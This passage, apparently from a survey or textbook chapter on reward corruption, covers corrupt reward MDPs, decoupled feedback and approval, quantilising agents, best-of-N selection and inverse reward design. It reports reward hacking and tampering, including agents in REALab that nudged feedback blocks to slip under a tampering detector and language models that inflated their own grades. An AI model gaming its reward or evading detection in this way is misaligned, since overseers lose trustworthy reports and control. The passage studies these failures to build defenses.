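### Knowing that the reward may be false

They make two assumptions. The first is that the reward is certain to be correct in some "safe" states, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that r̂ is always within some small ε of r*, but all their examples violate that. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum while the true reward is small or zero.

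The second assumption makes the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, and good states are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents can rarely stay where they like outside bandits and toy problems, but a negative result is stronger if it holds even in an easy environment.

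The limit on corruption already blocks the twin argument in most cases, since the twin has to falsify almost every state. Yet two corrupt states are enough for a second negative result, which concerns two agents. One maximizes the expected observed reward. The other is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for every environment in the class, updates these probabilities as it sees rewards, and maximizes the expected *true* reward. If it concludes that a state is probably corrupt, it stays away. For any q of at least 2, and at least q risky states, there is a class that meets both assumptions and in which both agents have a long-run regret per step of

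1 − 1/|S_risky|,

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. With a hundred of them, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

Take five risky states, any of which the agent can reach in one step.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, if no state is corrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, if states 1 and 5 are corrupt | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

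An agent that maximizes observed reward goes to state 5 and stays there. If states 1 and 5 are corrupt, it receives a true reward of 0.2 per step when it could have received 1.0, so it loses 0.8 per step, which is 1 − 1/5.

The Bayesian agent knows that both rows are possible. Suppose it gives the uncorrupted world a probability of 0.9 and the corrupted one 0.1. Both worlds produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio at nine to one even after a million visits. The expected true reward of state 5 stays at 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the agent settles there too. A more suspicious agent might distrust the reward of 1.0 and settle in state 4. But in another possible world states 1 and 4 are the corrupt ones, and there this agent also loses 0.8.

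So the Bayesian agent fails for lack of data. It knows that the signal may be false, but it gets a reading of a state's reward only while in that state, and nothing it sees elsewhere helps it tell whether the reading was right. Other learners can correct randomly flipped rewards because they know how often the channel errs or can estimate this from readings that disagree.

The result for the Bayesian agent depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. In at least one environment of the class, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has seen the observed reward of every state. Everitt and colleagues note that almost every prior meets this condition, though some very uniform ones may not. Under such a prior, several states could tie for the highest expected true reward, and the proof needs a single best state.

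Pessimism does not help the agent here either, although it does help in monitored MDPs, where some rewards are missing. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that their agent, which assumes the worst about any reward it can never observe, comes close to the best policy for that worst case in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. But their agent knows which rewards are missing. In the five-state example, any state might really be worth 0.2, so an agent that assumes the worst about each state finds them all equally bad.

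*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. A CRMDP with no limit on corruption is hopeless because the true reward might be the same everywhere.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Both theorems are open to the objection that they use an environment chosen after the policy is known, which is not usually how environments arise. The Bayesian agent in the example expects to lose 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per step in state 5, while picking one of the five states at random loses 0.4 per step on average in either world. If its prior is accurate, the agent is right to go to state 5, and its high regret comes from a world it had good reason to think unlikely.

 

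Someone has to supply that prior, though, and in a CRMDP the data may never correct it. Errors are also correlated with the agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues point out that in all their examples, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers.

Another reply is that simple explanations deserve more weight, which is the usual response to no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested this reply on a related problem, in which an agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. They describe the person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns R into behavior. A person who wants R and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants −R but acts against that goal. The two descriptions are about equally short, so the agent cannot choose between them by preferring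 the simpler one. The bound of half the worst regret also applies to this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing them.

A simplicity prior works somewhat better in a CRMDP, but it still fails. "Every reading is right" is a shorter description than "every reading is reversed", so a robot with this prior rejects the twin. But "every reading is right" is also shorter than "every reading is right except in the shower", so the robot trusts the reading it gets in the shower and stays there.

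Knowing something about the shape of the errors helps. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that the agent can solve a CRMDP if the corruption is "spiky" enough, meaning that true rewards change gradually between nearby states and false rewards stand out against them.

For example, suppose that five rooms lie along a corridor and that the true reward changes by at most 0.1 from one room to the next. The readings are 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5. The third reading conflicts with the other four, which are consistent with one another. The agent can conclude that the third reading is false and that the true reward there is between 0.3 and 0.5. It loses nothing by going to the fifth room instead, where the reward is 0.5.

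Mancuso and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the corrupt states, after which the agent can use any common reinforcement learning method. The regret is zero if some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states. Otherwise, the agent may have to pass through a state whose exact true reward is unknown. In two simple gridworlds, the algorithm detected the corrupt states and learned the optimal policy.

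The assumption excludes the twin because the twin needs false readings nearly everywhere, and those would not stand out. Gradual change alone would not exclude it, since 1 − r* changes as gradually as r*. The method would also fail if damp had spread along the corridor and raised the readings a little more in each room, because no two readings would conflict. The agent has to know which states are close together and how fast the true reward can change. For cleanliness or helpfulness, nobody has a measure of distance as natural as the length of a corridor.

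Learning also becomes possible if a state gives false readings only some of the time. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that, on average, a fraction ε of the rewards for each state and action is corrupt. If the true rewards are free of noise and ε is below one half, the median reading eventually equals the true reward. With noise of standard deviation σ, some error is unavoidable, because two MDPs can produce identical observations while their optimal values differ by an amount of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). An agent can therefore cope with a shower that shorts the sensor on three visits out of ten, but not with one that shorts it every time, because the median reading is then false too.

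Some tests of state-dependent corruption use a milder version. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026), corruption occurs only in one region of the state space, and even there the agent receives the true reward 70 percent of the time.

### Later versions of the model

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) addresses this question with the corrupt feedback MDP, which extends the CRMDP from rewards to any kind of feedback, including demonstrations and advice. On each step the agent acts and may also send a query, such as a question about an action it has not taken. The feedback provider's true reply passes through a corruption function that depends on the next state before reaching the agent.

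The model also separates two functions of reward in an ordinary MDP. The true reward measures how well the agent did, and nothing can tamper with it. The agent learns from the feedback, which is open to interference. Kumar and colleagues call the usual view, that the agent always receives the true feedback, the "secure feedback assumption". They still assume that the true reward captures what the user wants.

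REALab is a simulated 3D world without a separate reward channel. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push both blocks. The system repositions one block at each update, so moving that block corrupts the reward only until the next update. The other block is the reference point, and moving it corrupts the reward permanently. Since the blocks' positions are part of the state, a fixed corruption function can describe an agent that tampers with its own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses the same model.

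The 2017 paper also assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) drops this assumption. The implemented reward depends on an observation, while the intended reward depends on the hidden state, and an action can affect the observation without changing the state. If doing the task produces a good observation half the time, and an action that accomplishes nothing produces one every time, the useless action earns more observed reward. The paper derives conditions under which such manipulation is strictly better than doing the task. In its experiments, language models graded their own work and inflated the grades when the grades determined their reward.

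*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Several of these environments score the agent on both the reward it observes and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In one of them, Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but stepping on a certain tile makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

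The prompts did not tell the models what the task was, so a low hidden score may partly reflect ignorance of the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in a grid version of the boat race. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the task from the layout of the grid and reached 48.42 without being told. The layout provided evidence about r* from outside the reward channel, which the agents in the two theorems do not have.

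Training on the observed reward did not encourage the models to use such evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in these environments, observed scores rose, but hidden scores did not and sometimes fell. They attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward before finding a safer one. That may well explain failures in tasks where safe behavior also earns a high observed reward. In Tomato Watering, though, the highest observed reward comes from the corrupt tile, so a model that explored more would be more likely to find that tile.

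## Two remedies: evidence from other states and randomised choice

The robot in the shower relies on its wet sensor because nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the reading. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to give the agent evidence about the shower from elsewhere, for example by letting it ask a person in the kitchen. The other, for agents that cannot get such evidence, is to pick at random among the states that look good instead of going to the one with the highest reading.

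### Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback gives each state s its own observed reward function r̂_s, which can cover other states as well. When the agent is in s, it receives the name of a randomly drawn state s′ and r̂_s(s′), the reward for s′ as observed from s. This value is blank if the agent can learn nothing about s′ while in s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every value is blank except r̂_s(s), the observed reward for the current state.

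A state is now corrupt if it distorts the readings the agent receives there, whichever states those readings describe. As before, at most q states are corrupt.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. Each pair below gives the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2.

| | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
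|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the true rewards must be (0, 1) unless both states are corrupt. With ordinary feedback, they could also be (0, 0), if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1), if state 1 is, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

If the two states had given different readings for state 1, the agent would have needed a reading from a third state to tell which was right. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe every state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is always right. Among 2q + 1 readings, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and give the same value, which the agent can identify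 by majority vote.

In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has seen every pair of states, which takes at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps in expectation. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between. For an open five-by-five grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but not that it is fast.

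Once the agent knows r*, it faces an ordinary MDP, where standard algorithms have sublinear regret. The Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected true reward, therefore has sublinear regret too. If its regret grew linearly in some environment it considers possible, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of an agent that first explores and then runs a standard algorithm. This is impossible, because the Bayesian agent minimizes expected regret under its prior.

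### Evaluations, stories and a supervisor's actions

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare three ways of teaching an agent what people want. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor occasionally carefully evaluates a situation. The supervisor can do this while the agent is back in the laboratory, so the agent can receive evidence about every other state while it is in a safe one.

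An agent can also learn values from stories, including news reports and novels. A story can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear stories in many places, so more than 2q states may well provide evidence about any given state. The agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but the evidence from other places would outweigh those stories.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case. A person's choice mostly reveals the relative value of states that are a few steps away, so each state may have too few observers. In one example the agent can go to room 1 or room 2 at will. It can also wait in room 2, in which case the person's action affects where it ends up. Whenever it waits there, it sees the person choose the action that favors room 2, and yet it ends up in room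 1 half the time. Two explanations fit:

- The person prefers room 2, but the action keeps the agent there only half the time.
- The person prefers room 1 and chose the other action, which works half the time, but the agent misperceives actions in room 2.

The agent can't test these explanations from room 1, because the person has no influence there. If it considers misperception the less likely explanation, it stays in room 2, and its regret is the highest possible if the person really prefers room 1. Everitt and colleagues note that this example took more work to construct than those for ordinary reinforcement learning, so agents of this kind may be less vulnerable.

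The theorem assumes that errors come from the state the agent is in and that few states cause them. That is plausible for a wet sensor, but much less so for people. If a supervisor misjudges a certain kind of situation, the evaluation is wrong wherever the agent receives it, and every state counts as corrupt. Suppose eleven raters each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging an answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.2 percent of the time. If the same false but confident wording misleads all of them at once, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and adding raters doesn't help. Shared errors may also explain why combining several learned reward models reduces the exploitation of their flaws but does not eliminate it, a finding that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites from earlier work.

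### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed a version for neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor rates single actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected rating, called approval, without planning ahead. Tampering adds an amount c to whatever rating the agent is about to receive.

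Suppose working has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating. An agent that receives ratings of its own actions gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. If it tampers half the time, tampering adds 5 on average to every rating, whichever action is being rated. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5. This difference of 1 is the same however often the agent tampers, even if it never does.

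The general argument is equally short for policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of an action in proportion to its rating. Write k for the action the agent asks about, δ(k) for its true approval and π(k) for its probability. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term is a product because c depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of k. Its second factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one. So on average the corruption has no effect on learning.

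Q-learning needs a further correction. The policy changes during training, and when it favors tampering, the agent both tampers more often and asks about tampering more often. Questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, even though the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently in each round. Uesato and colleagues correct this by making the update for an action larger when the agent rarely asks about it. They ran each version of the two-action example 100 times. With the correction, the agent preferred the right action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs. When the agent asked about the actions it took, it did so in none.

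They also tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. In one task the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learns from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
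| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without planning. Agents that used it moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and the policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff.

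Decoupled approval reached at least 80 percent of the supervisor's return in all 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, while ordinary approval did so in 35 percent. In a second REALab task, where the supervisor disapproved of tampering, the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. The supervisor in all these tests was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so the tests do not show how well human approval would work.

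The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own rating. An assistant might talk its user into approving of persuasion. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the rating only when the agent asks about tampering. An agent that tampers half the time then sees an average rating of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper more. If it tampers less than a tenth of the time, working still has the higher average, and the agent eventually stops tampering. Uesato and colleagues suggest that guarantees of this kind might hold as long as such actions start out rare enough.

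Decoupling also makes the supervisor's task harder, because the supervisor must judge actions whose results nobody will see. *MONA* (2025) combines approval with short-sighted training for language-model agents. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this can prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In the apple experiment, agents without foresight still tampered when a single move was enough, which suggests why the claim is limited to hacking that takes several steps.

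### Quantilising agents

The other remedy needs no new source of evidence. Jessica Taylor proposed it, and *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as a formal version of "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. Everitt and colleagues adapt it to CRMDPs. Their quantilising agent has a threshold δ between 0 and 1 and works as follows.

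1. Walk at random until every state has had at least one visit.
2. List all states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. Pick one of them at random, with equal probabilities, go there and stay.

The bound on its regret uses the same easy environment as the negative result for the Bayesian agent, in which at most q states are corrupt and at most a fraction δ of states have a reward below δ. For simplicity, we assume that no state is known to be safe.

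The list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. In the worst case, q of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, while the rest have a true reward of exactly δ. The chance of picking a corrupt state is at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and no policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the average regret is at most

1 − δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

A high threshold makes the honest states on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list, so that corrupt states make up more of it. To find the best compromise, write x for 1 − δ and f for the fraction of corrupt states, q/|S|. The agent's guaranteed reward is

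(1 − x)(1 − f/x) = 1 + f − x − f/x,

which is highest at x = √f. The threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

If two states out of 2,000 may be corrupt, the Bayesian agent can lose 0.9995 per step and the quantilising agent at most about 0.06. But this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of corrupt states grows. In an environment this easy, the average true reward of all states is at least 1/2, so an agent that ignores its readings and stays in a random state has an expected regret of at most 0.5. Once more than about 8.6 percent of states are corrupt, the quantilising agent's bound is above 0.5. Its actual regret may still be lower than the bound, which assumes that every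 uncorrupted state on the list has a true reward of only δ.

Everitt and colleagues compare the method to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first prevents anyone from deliberately choosing a slow one. Randomising the choice of state protects the agent in the same way, though it would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random.

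### Why soft-max and ε-greedy choice do not help

Many learning algorithms already act at random some of the time. For example, an ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. Like the soft-max agent, it randomises over actions, whereas the quantilising agent randomises over states.

The difference matters when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Suppose the agent has ten actions. One leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.9, and the other nine lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Even choosing actions at random leads to the corrupt state 90 percent of the time, for a regret of 0.81 per step. The soft-max and ε-greedy agents do worse because they favour the nine actions, which have the higher observed reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 picks each of the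 two states with probability 1/2, since both have observed rewards above the threshold, so its expected regret is 0.45.

In Çağatan and Zhao's language-model experiments, two ways of adding randomness also failed to close the gap between observed and hidden reward. One was entropy regularization, which rewards a model during training for keeping its choices varied. The other was prompts that encouraged exploration.

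### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent on the same grid as Q-learning and soft-max. The grid has 25 tiles, one of them corrupt, and its goal tiles are worth 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Soft-max | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
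| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent earned far more true reward than the others. Its results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, because it stays permanently on whichever tile it picks. Its observed reward was about the same as Q-learning's, so an engineer who saw only r̂ could hardly have told the two agents apart.

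Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile exceed any of the three thresholds. Picking among them with equal probability should give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly match these averages. With one goal tile, however, the agent earned only 0.049 at δ = 0.8, and its observed reward of 0.979 means it was nearly always on the corrupt tile. The definition of the agent does not explain this result.

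The grid also violates the assumption that good states are common, since at least 20 of its 25 tiles give only 0.1. The theorem would otherwise guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 at δ = 0.8. When high-reward states are rare, a single corrupt state makes up a large part of the list.

### When the agent cannot stay in one place

Most agents have to keep moving to earn reward. Picking at random among policies with a high observed reward does not reliably protect these agents from corrupted reward, because many of the policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the method therefore ensures that the policies it chooses from earn their reward in different states.

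A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the observed reward. A set of n states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/n. For example, if a policy cycles through four states, two of which have an observed reward of 1, each of those two contributes 1/4, and together they support the policy at level 1/2. The agent finds non-overlapping supporting sets that cover as many states as possible, picks a state at random from all the sets, and follows the policy that state's set supports. A policy that draws its reward from many states is more likely to be chosen. The average regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/n_δ), where n_δ is the total number of states in these sets.

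Everitt and colleagues intend this agent for theory only. It has to estimate the value of every stationary policy, and a grid with 25 states and five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. The guarantee may also be weak. If the agent spends nine steps in ten travelling between rewards, its average observed reward is at most about 0.1, so δ can't be much higher and the bound is about 0.9 or worse. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem, with an unknown penalty in the reward function instead of corrupt states.

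For the boat race, Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent would need to give up only about 20 percent of the score to choose from a wide range of winning policies. That also requires winning policies to earn their points in many different places on the course. An agent that hijacks its reward channel might receive far more reward than any policy could earn without hijacking, so the agent would have to give up more observed reward to avoid this. But few policies may lead to hijacking, in which case the agent would be unlikely to pick one.

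### Starting from human behavior

In Taylor's original version, the agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share p of that distribution. No action becomes more than 1/p times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm from any unforeseen side effect grows by at most the same factor. If people exploit some loophole once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that picks from the top tenth exploits it at most once in 100.

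*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this randomised choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but also raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from. MIRI also acknowledges that the method is weaker when decisions are repeated. If the agent picks from the top tenth five times in a row, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

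*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. If the proxy reward never underestimates the true reward, and overestimates it by at most k on average in human demonstrations, the agent's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/p. If the proxy can also underestimate the true reward by any amount, large errors in both directions may cancel in the average. Selecting for a high proxy reward could then keep mainly the overestimates, so only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

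Carey tested this on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilising agents imitated only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, and in all three games they had higher true scores than the agents that maximised the proxy. They did substantially better than agents that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping game, and only when they used the top 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than those agents in the other two games, including a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied.

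Best-of-N sampling, now common in language models, is closely related to quantilising. A model generates N answers, and a learned reward model selects the one it scores highest. A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, calls this simpler than quantilising and almost as good. Selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so N corresponds to 1/p. With N = 75, a flaw that occurs in one answer out of 1,000 could appear in up to 7.5 percent of selected answers.

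Newer methods add randomness to the selection. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. A single parameter, the average number of candidates, controls how strongly the method selects for reward.

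*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots. As N grew, ordinary best-of-N increasingly chose candidate actions whose scores were too optimistic. With N fixed at 75, the paper compared four degrees of randomness with ordinary best-of-N in 60 cases, each repeated ten times. The benefit of soft selection was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

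*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doubts that limiting optimisation in this way is worth the loss of performance, because the limit restricts an agent's planning everywhere. A quantilising agent has no evidence about which rewards are wrong, so it also gives up reward in states where the readings are correct.

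## Treating the written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

A quantilising agent treats all high rewards as equally suspect. It could be more selective if it had information about how its reward function was written, because a designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks it only in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the written function as an observation about what its designer wants, made with those situations in mind.

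In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward function favors quick routes and penalizes grass, and it works wherever she tests it. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Her function doesn't penalize lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that takes the function literally drives into it. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests. Her choice of function is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and a robot that knows what she tested can infer this.

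Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The listener infers this by considering what else the speaker could have said, just as the robot considers which other reward functions Alice could have written.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

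The reward design problem comes from the work of Singh and colleagues on where rewards come from. It has four parts:

- a true reward function r*, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a world model M̃, which is an MDP without rewards and represents the training situations;
- a set of proxy reward functions that the designer can choose from;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) when the agent receives a given proxy in M̃.

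The designer's task is to pick the proxy r̂ that makes the agent earn the most true reward in M̃. Singh and colleagues assume that the agent has limited abilities, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer makes mistakes.

In the inverse problem, the agent knows the proxy, the set it came from, the world model and the agent model, and has to infer r*. Both reward functions are weighted sums of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each terrain, so r*(ξ) = w*·φ(ξ) and r̂(ξ) = w̃·φ(ξ). A designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more true reward it leads to in training:

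P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]).

The expectation runs over the trajectories that the agent follows in M̃ when it receives w̃. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ_v) dv.

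Here P(w) is the prior, φ̃ denotes the average features of the agent's behavior under w̃, and φ_v denotes the average features under another proxy v.

### Grass, which the designer tested

Suppose the training world offers two routes to the target, six steps on dirt or four steps on grass. Each step on dirt has a weight of −1. The true weight of grass is either −1 or −3, with equal prior probability, and the designer can write either number. The designer writes −3, so the robot takes the dirt route. The inference below uses β = 1.

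| True weight of grass | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability that the designer writes −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.119 |

The probability that the true weight is −3 rises from 0.5 to 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.119), or about 0.89, so the robot is fairly sure about grass but allows for a mistake.

The dirt route is worth −6 in both rows, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same for both weights and the whole difference comes from Z(w). The robot therefore can't leave Z(w) out, but it is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written to find the resulting behavior. Common sampling methods avoid computing the normalizing constant of Bayes' rule because it cancels when they compare two candidate weights, but Z(w) differs between candidates and does not cancel.

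Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, to which they add the candidate w itself because this worked better in practice. The second integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This amounts to finding the optimal behavior for the proxy reward in the training world, treating that behavior as β demonstrations, and running inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. A more skilled designer has a larger β, so the behavior counts as more demonstrations.

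### Lava, which the designer did not test

Now let the weight of lava be −10, 0 or +1, with equal prior probabilities that do not depend on the weight of grass. No route in training crosses lava, so this weight is multiplied by zero in exp(β w·φ̃) and everywhere in Z(w). The likelihood is therefore the same for all three values, so the posterior for lava's weight equals the prior. The weight of 0 that the designer's function gives lava does not affect this result.

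After deployment, the robot can take a detour of eight steps on dirt or a shortcut of three steps on dirt and one on lava.

| Planner | Weight used for lava | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0, as written | −3 | −8 | Shortcut |
| Expected value | −3, the average | −6 | −8 | Shortcut |
| Worst case | −10, the lowest | −13 | −8 | Detour |

The expected-value planner enters the lava even though it assigns some probability to lava being terrible. Maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the spread of the posterior has no effect. This planner takes the detour only if the average weight for lava is below −5. If the other two values stay equally likely, −10 would need a probability above about 52 percent, and that probability has to come from the prior.

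For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a worst-case planner. It samples weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose worst result across those samples is best. The detour gains 5 if lava has a weight of −10, loses 5 if lava is harmless, and loses 6 if lava is worth +1. The planner takes the detour even though, by the robot's own probabilities, it is worse by 2 on average. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar good thing for the same reason, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expect that the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

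### The choice of zero point

Adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory doesn't change an expected-value planner's choice. It also leaves the posterior unchanged, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for constant shifts in the features. But it can change a worst-case planner's choice, because the amount added can depend on the uncertain weights.

In the lava example, suppose the robot measures both routes relative to the shortcut. The shortcut is then worth 0 whatever the weight of lava, x, and the detour is worth −8 − (−3 + x) = −5 − x, which is 5, −5 or −6. The detour's worst case is −6, so the robot takes the shortcut through the lava. If it measures both routes relative to the detour instead, the detour is worth 0 and the shortcut is worth 5 + x, with a worst case of −5, so the robot takes the detour. The robot has the same beliefs in both cases, but its choice changes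 because the route used as the zero point always has a worst case of 0.

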